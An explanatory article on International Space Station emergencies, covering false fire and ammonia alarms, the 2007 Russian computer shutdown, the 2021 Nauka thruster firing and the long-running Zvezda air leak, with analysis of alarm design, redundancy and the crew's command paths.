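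When the crew find the source of a fire, they switch off the equipment behind the panel. Many racks have a switch that does this instantly. If the fire continues, they use an extinguisher, then shut down part of the module's power, then shut down all of it and leave. At any point, they may stop fighting the fire and seal the module if they don't feel comfortable continuing. Tobias and McMillan call this the crew's prerogative.

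The analyser also helps the crew judge whether the alarm is real. In November 2015, an alarm went off for a rack in Columbus, the European laboratory. The crew measured 19 parts per million of carbon monoxide inside the rack, rising to 22, while the air in the rest of the module was clear. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) recorded the incident as a combustion event. The readings were well below the 200 parts per million at which crews put on masks.

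### Twenty false alarms and one with smoke

Such events are rare compared with false alarms. Chen and colleagues counted 20 or more false fire responses in the six years before their 2025 paper, or about one every four months. Dust, faulty data or badly configured software often caused them.

Their claim that every automatic fire response in those six years was false needs a caveat. In September 2021, an alarm sounded in Zvezda, the Russian service module, and the crew reported smoke and a smell of burnt plastic, according to Live Science's *Smoke sets off alarms on the International Space Station*. The Russian space agency said in a statement carried by Fox News that a smoke detector triggered the alarm while batteries were charging. Chen and colleagues may have counted only responses in the US segment, or treated smoke without flames as a false alarm.

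False alarms can damage equipment, because an abrupt shutdown can harm an oxygen generator. That risk is worth taking in a fire, but not every few months because of dust. False alarms may also wear down crews' and controllers' trust in the alarms, as the NASA researcher David Urban warned in *Orbital Fire Brigade*. In *Captain's Log* (2018), the astronaut Scott Tingle describes dust alarms as routine but says the crew took every one seriously, which is some evidence that station crews haven't lost that trust.

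The usual remedy is to inhibit the detectors before dusty work. This needs no extra equipment, but the crew can then detect a fire only if someone is close enough to notice it. Keeping the inhibition short limits the risk. NASA (2013) reported that in July 2013, after two Russian detectors set off a false fire response, specialists on the ground inhibited the detection software and switched it back on eight minutes later.

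Raising the detectors' alarm threshold to ignore dust could make them miss more electrical fires at any time, whereas inhibiting them removes their protection only during dusty work. The detectors already miss some kinds of smoke. Researchers from NASA and NIST, the US standards institute, heated five common spacecraft materials aboard the station and passed the smoke through the type of detector used there. It easily picked up smoke from cotton, silicone rubber and foam, but often missed the finer particles from Teflon and Kapton, which are common in electronics, the most likely source of a fire in space.

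### One false alarm causes another

In November 2009 the station's automatic response to a false alarm set off a second alarm. Poisk, a Russian module that had arrived a week earlier, sent a false signal of pressure loss on the night of 19 November, while the space shuttle Atlantis was docked. The alarm woke 12 people. Mission control took about 45 minutes to establish that there was no leak, according to Moskowitz (2009), in *Astronauts Unfazed by False Alarms in Space*. By then the software had stopped the fans, and stopping them disturbed dust that set off a fire alarm in Columbus.

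The same thing happened the next night, when two astronauts, Michael Foreman and Randolph Bresnik, were sleeping in the airlock at a reduced pressure of 10.2 psi to clear nitrogen from their blood before a spacewalk. The software raised the airlock to the same pressure as the rest of the station so that they could get out, as they would have needed to in a real leak. Harwood (2009), in *Astronauts prep for mission's second spacewalk*, reports that they put on oxygen masks to try to save the preparation. They had to give up because the equipment took too long to restart. Deccan Herald's *Station alarms delay spacewalk* reports that getting the fans working again took about an hour. Flight controllers delayed the spacewalk by about an hour and a half and shortened it by 30 minutes.

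Chen and colleagues almost certainly describe the same event, though they give no date. They also report that a false pressure alarm led the software to let air into an airlock that was at 10.2 psi, and that the resulting dust set off a false fire alarm. They attribute the fire alarm to the rush of air into the airlock, whereas NASA's *STS-129 MCC Status Report #10* attributed it to the ventilation shutdown. Both explanations could be right. Detectors went off that night in the airlock and in Columbus, and the one in Columbus had also gone off the night before, when nobody was sleeping in the airlock.

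Engineers changed the software to inhibit the smoke detectors while it responds to a pressure loss. This prevents the second false alarm but leaves the station without automatic fire detection during that response. Debris that pierced the hull could also damage wiring and start a fire, which the crew would have to notice themselves while looking for the leak. The change also does not prevent a false pressure signal like the one from Poisk. Engineers were still investigating the cause of that signal, according to *Superb EVA-2 highlights FD6* (2009).

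### Fixes to sensors and alarm routes

Another fault involved the pressure control assemblies, units that combine pressure sensors with a valve for venting air overboard. The original response to a leak cut power to these units so that they couldn't vent air. This also turned off the station's most accurate pressure sensors, which the crew needed during a leak to calculate reserve time.

The software now turns the units off and on again. This restores the readings but presumably interrupts them briefly, and it relies on the units restarting properly during an emergency. If they don't, the crew still have the handheld gauge, which is less accurate but works without power.

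A docked cargo ship kept sending false fire alarms to the station, so operators inhibited what they believed was the signal's main route. The alarms continued because the signal was also reaching the station's computers by a second route. Chen and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test every input and output for emergency commands. Blocking both routes would have stopped the false alarms, but it could also have kept a real fire on the cargo ship from setting off the station's alarm.

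## The false ammonia alarm of January 2015

On 14 January 2015 the International Space Station's software set off an alarm for an ammonia leak in the US segment. The crew put on masks and shut themselves in the Russian segment for most of the day, but there was no leak. As in November 2009, the response to a false alarm had side effects, and this time one of them looked like proof of a leak.

### Why ammonia is the most feared leak

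Inside the US segment, water carries heat from the equipment. Outside, where water would freeze, ammonia carries the heat to the radiators. The two fluids flow past each other, separated by metal, in ten heat exchangers mounted outside the hull. The Russian segment has no ammonia.

The ammonia is at a pressure of about 2,000 kilopascals and the water at about 190, according to Duchesne, Sweterlitsch and colleagues in *Impacts of an Ammonia Leak on the Cabin Atmosphere*. If the metal between them cracks, the higher pressure pushes ammonia into the water loop. The ammonia fills the accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in the water's volume, then raises the pressure until the weakest part of the loop bursts. That is probably the gas trap, a device inside the cabin that removes bubbles from the water.

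How long this takes depends on the size of the hole. *Ammonia Release on ISS* (Macatangay, 2009) gives 10.75 minutes for a hole 1.27 mm across and 10.6 seconds for one ten times as wide. With the smaller hole, the average ammonia level in the completed station would reach 700 parts per million (ppm) about 15 seconds after the trap burst, and 2,000 ppm within 45 seconds. American workplace standards treat 300 ppm as an immediate danger to life, and half an hour at 2,500 ppm is fatal.

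The station also has no adequate way to clean that much ammonia out of its air. Tobias and McMillan write that even if everyone escaped, the crew would lose at least the use of the US segment.

### What the software looks for

The software behind the alarm inferred an ammonia leak from conditions in the water loop rather than measuring ammonia in the air. In 2009, it issued a warning and bypassed the heat exchanger when the accumulator was more than 90% full. A crew member then had to press a button to stop the ventilation between modules.

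That meant a person had to act urgently on an alarm ranked below an emergency. In 2012 NASA reclassified the alarm as an emergency and added new automatic detection software. It also trained crews to assume that any toxic-air alarm they couldn't explain meant ammonia.

The ventilation must stop because moving air would carry ammonia to the crew's refuge. Duchesne and colleagues simulated a leak with the automatic response used in 2012, which stopped the fans between modules but left those inside them running. Fifteen minutes after the gas trap burst, the ammonia concentration in the passage to the Russian segment averaged 10,000 ppm. With every fan off, it averaged 65 ppm. Engineers therefore began changing the software to switch off more fans.

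The 2015 alarm went off with the accumulator at only 55.62%, so engineers had evidently changed the detection test since 2009. A more sensitive test gives the crew more time, but it also lets a smaller sensor error trigger an evacuation.

### Two evacuations in one morning

The alarm reached mission control at 2:49 a.m. in Houston, or 08:49 GMT, according to an excerpt NASA published from its flight directors' book. NASA's daily report puts it about an hour later, but the earlier time fits better with other accounts, in which the crew returned about 11 hours after the alarm.

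Ungar, Rankin and colleagues (2015) report in *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* that the accumulator reading for a water loop in Node 2 instantly jumped by 15%. According to Harding's *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*, which draws on engineers' notes, three circuit cards in the computer that relayed the reading failed their self-tests two seconds after the alarm. Controllers could no longer see the accumulator level, so they couldn't tell whether it was still rising.

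The crew didn't wait for them to find out. In Houston, a controller checking the data told the flight director to expect the crew to start the emergency response. Aboard the station, Samantha Cristoforetti saw the red ammonia light on an alarm panel. In a logbook that the European Space Agency (ESA) published three days later, she writes that she noticed no smell but "certainly didn't sniff around much" before putting on a mask.

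Her crewmate Terry Virts also smelled nothing and left anyway. He told TIME that instructors used to say, "if you smell ammonia, don't worry for long, because you're going to die". They were exaggerating, since people can smell ammonia at 5 ppm or less, far below a dangerous level. But if the air can go from clean to 700 ppm in 15 seconds, smelling nothing doesn't mean it is safe to stay.

Four people went to the Russian segment, where two cosmonauts were already working, and closed the hatch. A few minutes later Houston declared a false alarm, because controllers had found no confirming signs of a leak and the data pointed to a computer fault. The crew went back and found the US segment unusually quiet because the automatic response had stopped the fans.

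Houston gave the all-clear early. With a 1.27 mm hole, the gas trap would have burst about ten minutes after the accumulator filled, so normal cabin pressure in the first few minutes couldn't rule out a leak. The controllers relied mostly on signs of a computer fault, and that diagnosis turned out to be correct.

The crew were still putting away the emergency equipment when Houston called again and ordered the ammonia response. Controllers had now seen a slight rise in cabin pressure. Everyone retreated a second time. Cristoforetti writes that as they closed the hatch they thought, even more than the first time, that they might never reopen it. They exchanged their oxygen masks, which ESA says last seven minutes, for respirators with ammonia filters, then tested the Russian segment's air and found it clean.

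From this point mission control made nearly all the decisions. Controllers stopped the pump in one of the two ammonia loops, closed off a tank holding about 130 kg of ammonia, and lowered the pressure by venting nitrogen from part of a radiator and letting ammonia expand into that part. They chose not to dump the ammonia overboard, which would have crippled the station for a long time. The crew didn't ask for updates, because they knew how busy the controllers were.

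At about noon GMT, Houston told the station's commander, Barry Wilmore, that a combination of sensor problems, partial computer failures and thermal effects might have looked like a leak (collectSPACE, *Ammonia leak alarm on space station has crew evacuate to Russian segment*, 2015). Controllers later switched the suspect computer off and on again, and the accumulator reading came back normal. After mission managers reviewed the situation, the crew reopened the hatch at 20:05 GMT.

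Houston asked for two people to go in first and test the air. Cristoforetti writes that Wilmore chose himself and Virts. NASA announced that Virts and Cristoforetti had gone, but a photograph caption on collectSPACE's page supports Cristoforetti's account. The two who went in found no ammonia.

### Did the response raise the pressure?

Mike Suffredini, the station program manager, said that day that the pressure rise might be a normal reaction to the events that followed the alarm, according to CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015). Harding reports that the ground teams came to the same conclusion. If they were right, the software's response to a false reading caused the pressure rise that sent the crew back behind the hatch.

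Harding's explanation is that reduced airflow increases air pressure, which is true, but the effect is far too small. The pressure of moving air is lower than that of still air by half the air's density times the square of its speed. For a draught of 0.2 metres per second, the difference is about 0.0002 mmHg, compared with a cabin pressure of about 745 mmHg.

Warming is a more plausible cause. In a sealed cabin, pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature:

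pressure rise = cabin pressure × (temperature rise ÷ absolute temperature)

At 745 mmHg and 24°C (297 kelvin), warming the air by 1°C raises the pressure by about 2.5 mmHg (745 ÷ 297). Stopping the fans keeps warm air from reaching the coolers. One kilowatt of heat that the coolers don't remove would warm the completed station's air by 0.6°C in seven or eight minutes, if none of it went into the walls and equipment.

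Harding also mentions the crew's breathing masks and the equipment shutdown. The masks could have contributed by releasing bottled oxygen. If four of them released 100 litres each, the pressure would rise by about 0.5 mmHg. The shutdown seems a less plausible cause, because equipment that is off gives out less heat. It would raise the pressure only if the equipment had been cooling the air or removing gas or moisture from it.

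The timing also suggests that the fan shutdown caused the pressure rise. The fans had been off since the first alarm. CBS News describes controllers powering down equipment after the second evacuation, but the pressure had risen before then, so those steps couldn't have caused it.

This doesn't prove that warming caused the pressure rise. Cristoforetti and CBS News describe the rise only as slight, and without its size it's impossible to say how much each effect contributed. But the same arithmetic shows that a small rise in cabin pressure is weak evidence of an ammonia leak, and that the air may be unsafe even if the pressure holds steady. At 2,000 ppm, ammonia adds about 1.5 mmHg, the same as warming the air by 0.6°C. At 300 ppm, it adds about 0.2 mmHg, the same as warming the air by less than a tenth of a degree.

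The pressure reading in the water loop may have misled controllers in a similar way. Ungar and colleagues write that controllers started the procedure for shutting down the ammonia loop after noticing rising pressure in the water loop. Bypassing a heat exchanger prevents the water from releasing its heat there, so it warms and expands, which could also have raised the pressure.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such a mistake can matter. Suppose controllers think there is a 1% chance of a leak, and that a leak would raise the cabin pressure 90% of the time. If they believe the pressure rises only 1% of the time without a leak, a rise should increase their estimate to about 48%. If they realise that stopping the fans raises the pressure half the time even without a leak, the estimate should increase only to about 1.8%. They might well still evacuate the crew, but they would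 have less reason to shut down a cooling loop.

### Evidence nobody could reach

The original reading already looked wrong. Ungar and colleagues point out that a leak large enough to cause an instantaneous jump would have filled the accumulator completely. Any change in its level should also have changed the loop's pressure immediately, and they found no such change. (Harding does report a rise of about 5 kPa, which may be the later rise that controllers noticed.)

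Software could make this comparison before raising an alarm. But if it required both readings to agree, one broken pressure sensor could prevent the alarm during a real leak. A safer design would still raise the alarm and show the crew and controllers that the readings disagreed.

Controllers got the missing reading by restarting the failed computer from Earth. Restarting it earlier might have resolved the alarm sooner, but they could also have lost any control the computer still provided.

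A direct measurement of the air would have been better, but Harding writes that the only instrument able to measure ammonia in the sealed-off area, an air quality monitor in the Japanese module, wasn't plugged in. Mission control couldn't plug it in remotely, and the crew couldn't reach it from their side of the hatch.

A second instrument in the same module, an experimental laser monitor that could detect ammonia from about 5 ppm, was working the whole time. Mudgett and Pilgrim show its readings for 14 January as a flat line in *Long-Term Demonstration of an Optical Multi-Gas Monitor on International Space Station*. The monitor recorded an average every 30 seconds, but the station sent its data to Earth only once a week.

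Live readings from the monitor would have been strong evidence against a large leak, though not conclusive at first. The Japanese module is next to Node 2, and with the fans off, ammonia might have taken some time to drift in. NASA later kept the monitor aboard as a stopgap ammonia detector.

### Whether to obey at once

The case for leaving immediately is that a real leak would allow little time. Duchesne and colleagues calculate that only about 2 g of ammonia gets into the Russian segment if the crew close the hatch to it five minutes after the gas trap bursts. In a simpler and more pessimistic model, in which ventilation keeps running and the crew take 15 minutes, ammonia in the Russian segment reaches about 4,600 ppm, which is close to a rapidly fatal level.

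Real leaks should be extremely rare, so almost every alarm will be false. Duchesne and colleagues cite a NASA estimate of a 1 in 1.4 million chance of a leak caused by a heat exchanger freezing. If the software works and people follow the procedures, the estimated chance falls to 1 in 10 billion billion.

The second figure is hard to believe after an incident in December 2013. While engineers worked on a faulty valve, one of the European laboratory's heat exchangers became cold enough for its water to freeze, which could have ruptured it. NASA's *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study* records that nobody recognised that the temperature was still falling. The estimate assumes that people follow procedures, so it is of limited use when the danger is that they overlook something.

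The false alarm did little direct harm. The crew lost a day of research, used up some emergency supplies, and slept away from their usual quarters because three modules still had no ventilation. An alarm the day before would have ruined a delicate biology experiment that Cristoforetti was working on.

Restarting the cooling loop was more worrying because it carried a small risk of causing a real ammonia leak. Lowering the loop's pressure in response to the false alarm had created an 18-litre bubble of ammonia vapour, and some of the liquid in the idle pipes had cooled to about −30°C. If that liquid flowed into a heat exchanger too quickly, it could freeze the water and crack the metal.

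The existing restart procedure would have taken more than ten days, so engineers calculated whether they could safely go faster. A detailed computer model gave a minimum metal temperature above 15°C, while a hand calculation gave 1.8°C. Both were above freezing, so the engineers went ahead with the faster restart. They later found that the model's figure was an average rather than the temperature at the coldest point, so the true margin was much closer to the hand calculation. The loop was ready to restart four days after the alarm.

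Evacuating the crew and shutting down the loop therefore require different standards of evidence. Moving to the Russian segment does little harm, is easy to reverse and may have to happen within minutes, so the crew are right to go before anyone has checked the alarm. Shutting down a loop is slow and risky to undo, so it is worth checking the alarm for a few minutes first, once the crew are safe. Controllers can't wait much longer, because a real leak would continue. Duchesne and colleagues calculated that ammonia would flow into the US segment for nearly four hours if nobody intervened.

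## The 2007 computer failure and the 2021 Nauka thruster firing

In 2015, controllers recovered their missing ammonia reading by restarting a computer from Earth. Russian controllers had tried the same thing in June 2007, when the computers that run the station's Russian segment shut down, but it didn't work. Two cosmonauts eventually got the computers running again with jumper cables. In July 2021 Nauka, a Russian module that had just docked, started firing its thrusters, and nobody aboard or on Earth could turn them off. Nobody disputed the crew's right to intervene in either case, but their ability to do so depended on whether they had a command path to the device.

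### Six computers shut down

The Russian segment had two sets of three computers. One set, the central computers, controlled the Elektron oxygen generator, the Vozdukh carbon dioxide remover and other equipment. The other set, the terminal computers, fired the thrusters that turn the station. Each set needed only one working computer, according to *Station computers brought to life after impromptu repair* (Harwood, 2007).

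The terminal computers crashed while astronauts from the space shuttle Atlantis were installing a new truss with solar arrays. An automated restart of both the terminal and central computers then hung, so the central computers were lost too. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), an article by the former NASA mission controller James Oberg, quotes an internal NASA report that dates the complete shutdown to 13 June.

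The Russian segment lost its oxygen generator, carbon dioxide scrubber, cooling and thrusters. Malik (2007) reports in *More Progress Made to Recover Space Station Computers* that the temperature in the Zvezda module rose to a little over 80°F (27°C). Lights, fans and communications kept working, and equipment in the US segment made up for some of the losses. NASA said the crew's air and water were in no immediate danger, according to Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007).

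It isn't clear whether the crew could have run the oxygen generator without the computers. Harwood (2007), in *Russian engineers continue computer troubleshooting*, writes that life support could be commanded independently. But Harwood reports only three computers out of action, so this may not have been true once the central computers were also down.

Attitude control, which keeps the station pointed the right way, was the more pressing problem. Gyroscopes in the US segment could hold the station steady, but they can absorb only a limited amount of turning force before thrusters have to reset them. Atlantis could supply the thrust while docked, but it was due to leave within days, so the engineers had to solve the problem before then.

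### Diagnosis from both ends

Russia had no communications satellites of its own for this work, so engineers in Moscow could exchange data with the computers only when the station passed over Russian ground stations. They sometimes had to wait overnight for the next pass.

The first suspected cause was electricity from the new solar array, because the computers were known to be sensitive to electrical noise. The crew put a signal analyser on the cables carrying the new array's power to the Russian segment, and engineers on the ground found nothing grossly wrong in the readings. The crew then disconnected the US power supply, and controllers in Moscow tried another restart on Russian power alone. Harwood (2007), in *Computers shut down again for more troubleshooting*, reports that the computers behaved much as they had the day before. They received power, and one briefly showed signs of working,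 but the controllers couldn't communicate with it properly.

On 15 June the station's commander, Fyodor Yurchikhin, and his crewmate Oleg Kotov used a jumper cable to bypass a suspect switch in the secondary power supply. Four of the six computers started. Engineers believed the other two had broken power supplies, but the cosmonauts tried the same bypass on them the next day and both started.

Yurchikhin said after landing that the solution was simple, "but we had to know where to put it", according to Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008). He described the crew as the last link in a long chain of people. The cosmonauts had to install the cable because Moscow couldn't, but they needed the specialists' help to know where it should go.

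### How a protective device became the common cause

The switches the cosmonauts bypassed were meant to protect the computers from power surges. If a surge was too large for the ordinary filters, a monitoring unit would send a "power off" command before the surge could do damage. Investigators later found that a single command line ran from this unit to all three supposedly redundant processing units. Corrosion had short-circuited the line, producing a false "power off" command that shut down all three.

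An example with invented numbers shows what a shared line does to redundancy. Suppose each of three computers has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, and the failures are independent. The chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the shared line has a 0.1% chance of sending a false command, the chance of losing all three becomes:

0.001 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand

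Adding a fourth computer would barely change the total, because the same line would switch it off too.

The designers had reason to want such a device, because a large surge can also destroy three computers at once if they share a power supply, but in guarding against that common cause of failure they introduced another. Giving each computer its own command line would have stopped a single short from disabling all of them, although moisture could still have corroded several neighbouring connectors.

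The moisture came from a malfunctioning dehumidifier nearby, part of the station's life-support equipment. It repeatedly switched on and off, releasing surges of water vapour, and its cold air sometimes chilled the cables enough for the water to condense. This malfunction therefore helped to shut down oxygen generation.

The cause was still unknown when the computers came back. Mike Suffredini, the station program manager, said then that electrical noise had probably tripped the protective circuits as the station grew. The jumper cables would have worked whether the fault was an oversensitive switch or a corroded wire, so their success didn't show which it was. Test instruments also failed to find the flaw. Weeks later, the cosmonauts took the equipment apart and found wet, corroded connector pins.

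### What physical access allowed

In effect, the jumper cables blocked the automatic shutdown. Someone only had to reach the connectors to install them, whereas a software command might have required one of the computers that wouldn't start.

The bypass removed some protection, as inhibiting a smoke detector does. Suffredini said that other circuits guarded the computers against excess current. IEEE Spectrum reports that the bypass left them exposed to real surges, although the power supply had settled by then. IEEE Spectrum's account is more convincing about the largest surges, because the designers had added the device for surges that the normal filters couldn't handle. Running for a few weeks with less protection was still better than having no computers.

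In August the crew replaced the damaged equipment with new units delivered by a cargo ship. One new cable was about 40 cm too short, so the cosmonauts inspected the old one, found no corrosion and kept it. They also made a barrier against the cold out of a surplus reference book and grey tape, then removed the jumper cables.

Engineers had prepared another way to control the station's orientation in case the computers did not recover. *ISS Contingency Attitude Control Recovery Method for Loss of Automatic Thruster Control* (Bedrossian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2008) describes a plan to slow any rotation by manually controlling the thrusters of docked Soyuz spacecraft and uncrewed Progress cargo ships. The station would settle into an orientation that Earth's gravity helps to maintain, and then its gyroscopes would turn it to its working orientation. The paper also analyzes stability, because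 corrections that are too late or too strong can make a swing worse. The plan would not have restarted the oxygen generator.

### A module nobody could turn off

The Nauka incident was a loss of attitude control, not a life-support failure. It matters here because the crew could see that a machine was doing something wrong but could not stop it.

Nauka docked on the morning of 29 July 2021, and about three hours later its thrusters fired. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a software failure in a statement carried by SpaceNews. The module had mistakenly carried out a command to fire its engines for withdrawal, so they were pushing it away from the station while it was firmly latched in place.

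Zebulon Scoville had just taken over as flight director in Houston when two messages indicated that the station was losing attitude control. He told the New York Times, in an interview republished by NZ Herald, that he first wondered whether the indication was false. He then looked at the video monitors and saw the thrusters firing. The cosmonauts also reported the unplanned firing to Moscow, according to Reuters' *Russia's Nauka space module experiences problem after docking with ISS* (2021).

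Nauka could receive commands only directly from a ground station in Russia, and the next pass was about 70 minutes away. In posts reproduced in *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021), Scoville explained that this was because the module had just docked and nobody had yet set up a way to send it commands through the station. People could still control the equipment around Nauka.

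| Equipment | Control during the firing |
|---|---|
| Nauka's thrusters | None until the next pass over Russia |
| Solar arrays | Controllers on Earth turned them to a safe position and locked them |
| Radiators | The crew locked them |
| Thrusters on Zvezda and a docked Progress | Available, and used to push against Nauka |

Locking the solar arrays was a precaution against the station's own thrusters as well as Nauka's. In a 2013 training note published by ESA, Samantha Cristoforetti explains that when the gyroscopes can't hold the station's orientation, the Russian thrusters take over. Their pulses could damage the large arrays unless someone first locks the arrays at a safe angle.

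Accounts differ on who fired the opposing thrusters. The New York Times article credits the crew. Odyssey (2021), a company that employed two of the flight controllers, writes that those two led the work of reconfiguring the station to use Zvezda's thrusters. Oberg (2021), in *Space Station Incident Demands Independent Investigation*, thinks the response was probably mostly or entirely automatic. The last two accounts could both be true, since controllers could have prepared the station and left the software to time the firings. How much the crew did remains unclear.

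### One and a half turns

A thruster turns a station more strongly when it has more force or when its line of thrust passes farther from the station's centre of mass. Zvezda's thrusters were at a disadvantage against Nauka's, so controllers switched to those on the Progress, which had more force and better leverage.

Nauka's thrusters stopped after 15 to 20 minutes. Space Today reports that they had run out of fuel, although Scoville said he didn't know why they stopped. The station regained attitude control at 12:29 p.m. Houston time, 47 minutes after losing it completely and before anyone could send Nauka a command. The opposing thrusters limited the spin and then returned the station to its correct orientation, but they probably didn't end Nauka's firing. With more fuel, Nauka could have kept firing against them until the ground pass.

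The station rotated about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, though NASA first announced a tilt of 45 degrees. It then made another half turn to return to its original orientation. The rotation peaked at 0.56 degrees per second, or nearly 11 minutes for a full turn. Someone 50 metres from the centre of rotation would have felt about one two-thousandth of normal gravity, so it's unsurprising that the crew noticed almost nothing. A crew can smell smoke or feel their ears pop when pressure drops, but they needed instruments or a view outside to detect the rotation.

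Scoville said the crew were never in danger. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Gizmodo that losing attitude control could in principle break up the station, but that the station probably hadn't come close to this. The hull may also have been at risk. Oberg notes that excessive bending where the Russian and American segments join would have called for quick leak checks.

Russian controllers inhibited Nauka's thrusters afterwards. In an opinion piece, Oberg criticises NASA for approving the docking when nobody aboard could quickly disarm them. The complaint is fair, but an inhibit is hard to time because a module needs working engines until it is securely attached, in case it has to back away. Engineers could have tested a command route through the station before docking, or made the engines lock automatically once both sets of latches had closed. The second method would need protection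 against a false latch signal, which could disable the engines during the approach.

Like Nauka, a docked Soyuz pushed the station out of position. In October 2021, its thrusters kept firing after a planned test should have ended, and controllers took up to 30 minutes to regain attitude control (Aitken, 2021, *Russian thrusters accidentally tilt International Space Station again*).

### Reaching the device far from Earth

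The cosmonauts in 2007 had days to work on equipment inside the cabin. Nauka's thrusters were outside, and they fired for less than 20 minutes. Under NASA's schedule for the day, the crew would open the hatch into Nauka only after mission control gave permission. Even if Nauka had a cut-off switch inside, the crew might have had to open that hatch to reach it while the module strained against its docking port. Physical access is too slow for a fault this fast unless the switch is already within reach, so the crew need a working command path before the engines can endanger them.

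The 70-minute wait was also longer than the longest round-trip radio delay between Earth and Mars, about 44 minutes. Although the station was only about 400 km up, its crew had to wait longer for help than a crew near Mars would with a continuous radio link. At the shortest Mars delay, a command from Earth could arrive about six minutes after the first sign of trouble if controllers decided instantly. At the longest delay, Nauka would have run out of fuel before the command arrived. People on Earth can't be the only ones able to control the thrusters of a ship that far away, or anything else that could kill its crew within minutes.

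Oberg argues in IEEE Spectrum that the 2007 failure would probably have been fatal on the way to Mars. Radio delay alone wouldn't have made it fatal, because Moscow was already working with long gaps between contacts, and two days would allow about 65 exchanges even at the longest delay. The cosmonauts also made the repair with what they had aboard. A Mars crew would be worse off because they would have no visiting shuttle to steer for them, no cargo ship bringing new parts and perhaps no second segment with its own life support. They would need separate backup equipment, spare parts, wiring diagrams and connectors they could reach.

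## The slow leak in the Zvezda module, 2019 to 2026

Zvezda, the Russian service module, has leaked air on and off since September 2019. Controllers have had years to decide what to do about it, whereas they had only minutes to deal with Nauka's thrusters. The air escapes through cracks in the PrK, a short tunnel at the rear of the module that leads to a docking port for Progress cargo ships. A hatch separates the tunnel from the rest of Zvezda.

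### Too slow for an alarm

Chen and colleagues describe three classes of leak on the station:

- Rapid depressurisation: at least 0.87 mmHg per minute.
- Fast leak: from 0.4 up to 0.87 mmHg per minute.
- Slow leak: less than 0.4 mmHg per minute.

Only the first class sets off the automatic response. The Zvezda leak has stayed below 2 mmHg per day, the smallest rate that people can reliably detect aboard. Each kilogram of lost air lowers the station's pressure by about 0.65 mmHg, based on Chen and colleagues' figures. The leak was releasing 0.54 kg a day when engineers first noticed it, according to NTD's *NASA Flags Cracks in International Space Station Tunnel*. That is about 0.35 mmHg per day. The leak peaked in April 2024 at about 1.1 mmHg per day, less than a thousandth of the rate that triggers the alarm.

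A more sensitive alarm would have caused false alarms. Air loses pressure as it cools, so an alarm set to catch a loss of 0.35 mmHg in a day would also have gone off whenever the cabin cooled by about a seventh of a degree Celsius. The low-pressure alarm wouldn't have helped, because the leak would have taken months to set it off, and people routinely add gas long before that.

Controllers on the ground can detect smaller losses because they track the station's air over weeks, long enough for temperature changes to even out. They also allow for the air the station loses in spacewalks, dockings and normal operation. In a November 2021 audit, NASA's Office of Inspector General put the normal loss before the leak at a stable 0.27 kg a day.

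That figure comes from the station's own record, not from a design limit. Ground tests would have been a poor substitute, since Chen and colleagues report that modules leak 12 to 15 times as much in orbit as they did on Earth. The first sign of the Zvezda leak was therefore a change from the station's usual behaviour, which someone had to judge large enough to investigate.

### Finding the cracks

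Finding a crack took about a year from that first sign. The basic method was the same as in an emergency, closing hatches and seeing where the pressure falls. Isolating a small compartment also makes a slow leak much easier to measure. If a compartment holds a hundredth of the station's air, a leak of 0.54 kg a day lowers its pressure by about 35 mmHg in the first day, or 1.5 mmHg an hour. A crew member can read that drop through the hatch window on a gauge left inside.

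In August 2020 the station's three crew members spent a weekend in Zvezda while controllers monitored the pressure in the other modules, which were closed off. The test did not cover Zvezda because the crew were living in it. In late September controllers woke the crew because the leak seemed to have grown suddenly, but a temporary change in temperature had caused the apparent growth.

Isolating modules narrows the search to a compartment, but the crew still has to find a crack that may be behind pipes, brackets or stored equipment. An ultrasonic detector can pick up escaping air if the probe is close enough, but a very small leak is hard to detect over the noise of pumps and fans. In October 2020 the cosmonauts released tea leaves in the tunnel and filmed where they drifted. They found a crack about 4 cm long and sealed it with temporary materials, according to Kommersant's *Глава «Роскосмоса»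 опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026). The leak slowed but didn't stop.

The hole in the docked Soyuz in August 2018 was a much simpler problem. It leaked more than 20 times as fast as Zvezda did at its worst, so controllers noticed it within hours. They judged that the crew were in no immediate danger, let them sleep and told them in the morning. Waiting eight hours would have lowered the cabin's pressure by only about 1%. Once the crew had traced the leak to the Soyuz, a cosmonaut plugged the hole with epoxy on a piece of gauze. The repair held, although the hole's origin was disputed (Reisinger, 2018, *NASA Issues Statement on Small ISS Leak Causing Problems With Russia*). In Zvezda, by contrast, new leaks have appeared after each round of sealing.

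### Seven years of sealing

The leak rates below are in kilograms of air a day, converted from pounds. The pressure column shows how much each leak would lower the whole station's pressure if the tunnel's hatch were open and nobody added gas.

| Date | Air lost per day | Pressure drop per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 0.54 kg | 0.35 mmHg |
| Lowest rate before 2024 | 0.09 kg | 0.06 mmHg |
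| February 2024 | 1.1 kg | 0.7 mmHg |
| April 2024 | 1.7 kg | 1.1 mmHg |
| After repairs later in 2024 | About 1.1 kg | 0.7 mmHg |
| January 2026 | No measurable loss from the tunnel | None |
| May 2026 | About 0.45 kg | 0.3 mmHg |
| Early June 2026 | 0.9 kg | 0.6 mmHg |

The lowest rate and the 2024 figures come from *Top 'safety risk' for the ISS is a leak*, a Space.com article. The lowest rate is well below the station's normal loss of 0.27 kg, so it must include only air lost through the tunnel. The 2019 figure may include the normal loss. If it does, the original leak was about half that figure.

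Even the highest of these leak rates was easy to manage, because the station carries enough air to replace what is lost and the crew can stop most of the leak by closing the tunnel's hatch. They close it when they don't need to reach a docked Progress.

A closed hatch makes the readings harder to interpret, though. If the pressure in the tunnel stops falling, the sealant may have worked, or air from the rest of the station may be seeping past the hatch seal as fast as it escapes through the cracks. In June 2025, the tunnel's pressure held steady after a repair, and NASA postponed a private astronaut mission while engineers investigated why. The trend in the station's total air can help distinguish the two explanations, because the station would still be losing air if the hatch seal were leaking into the tunnel. But that trend takes time to detect, for the same reasons that the leak was hard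 to notice at first.

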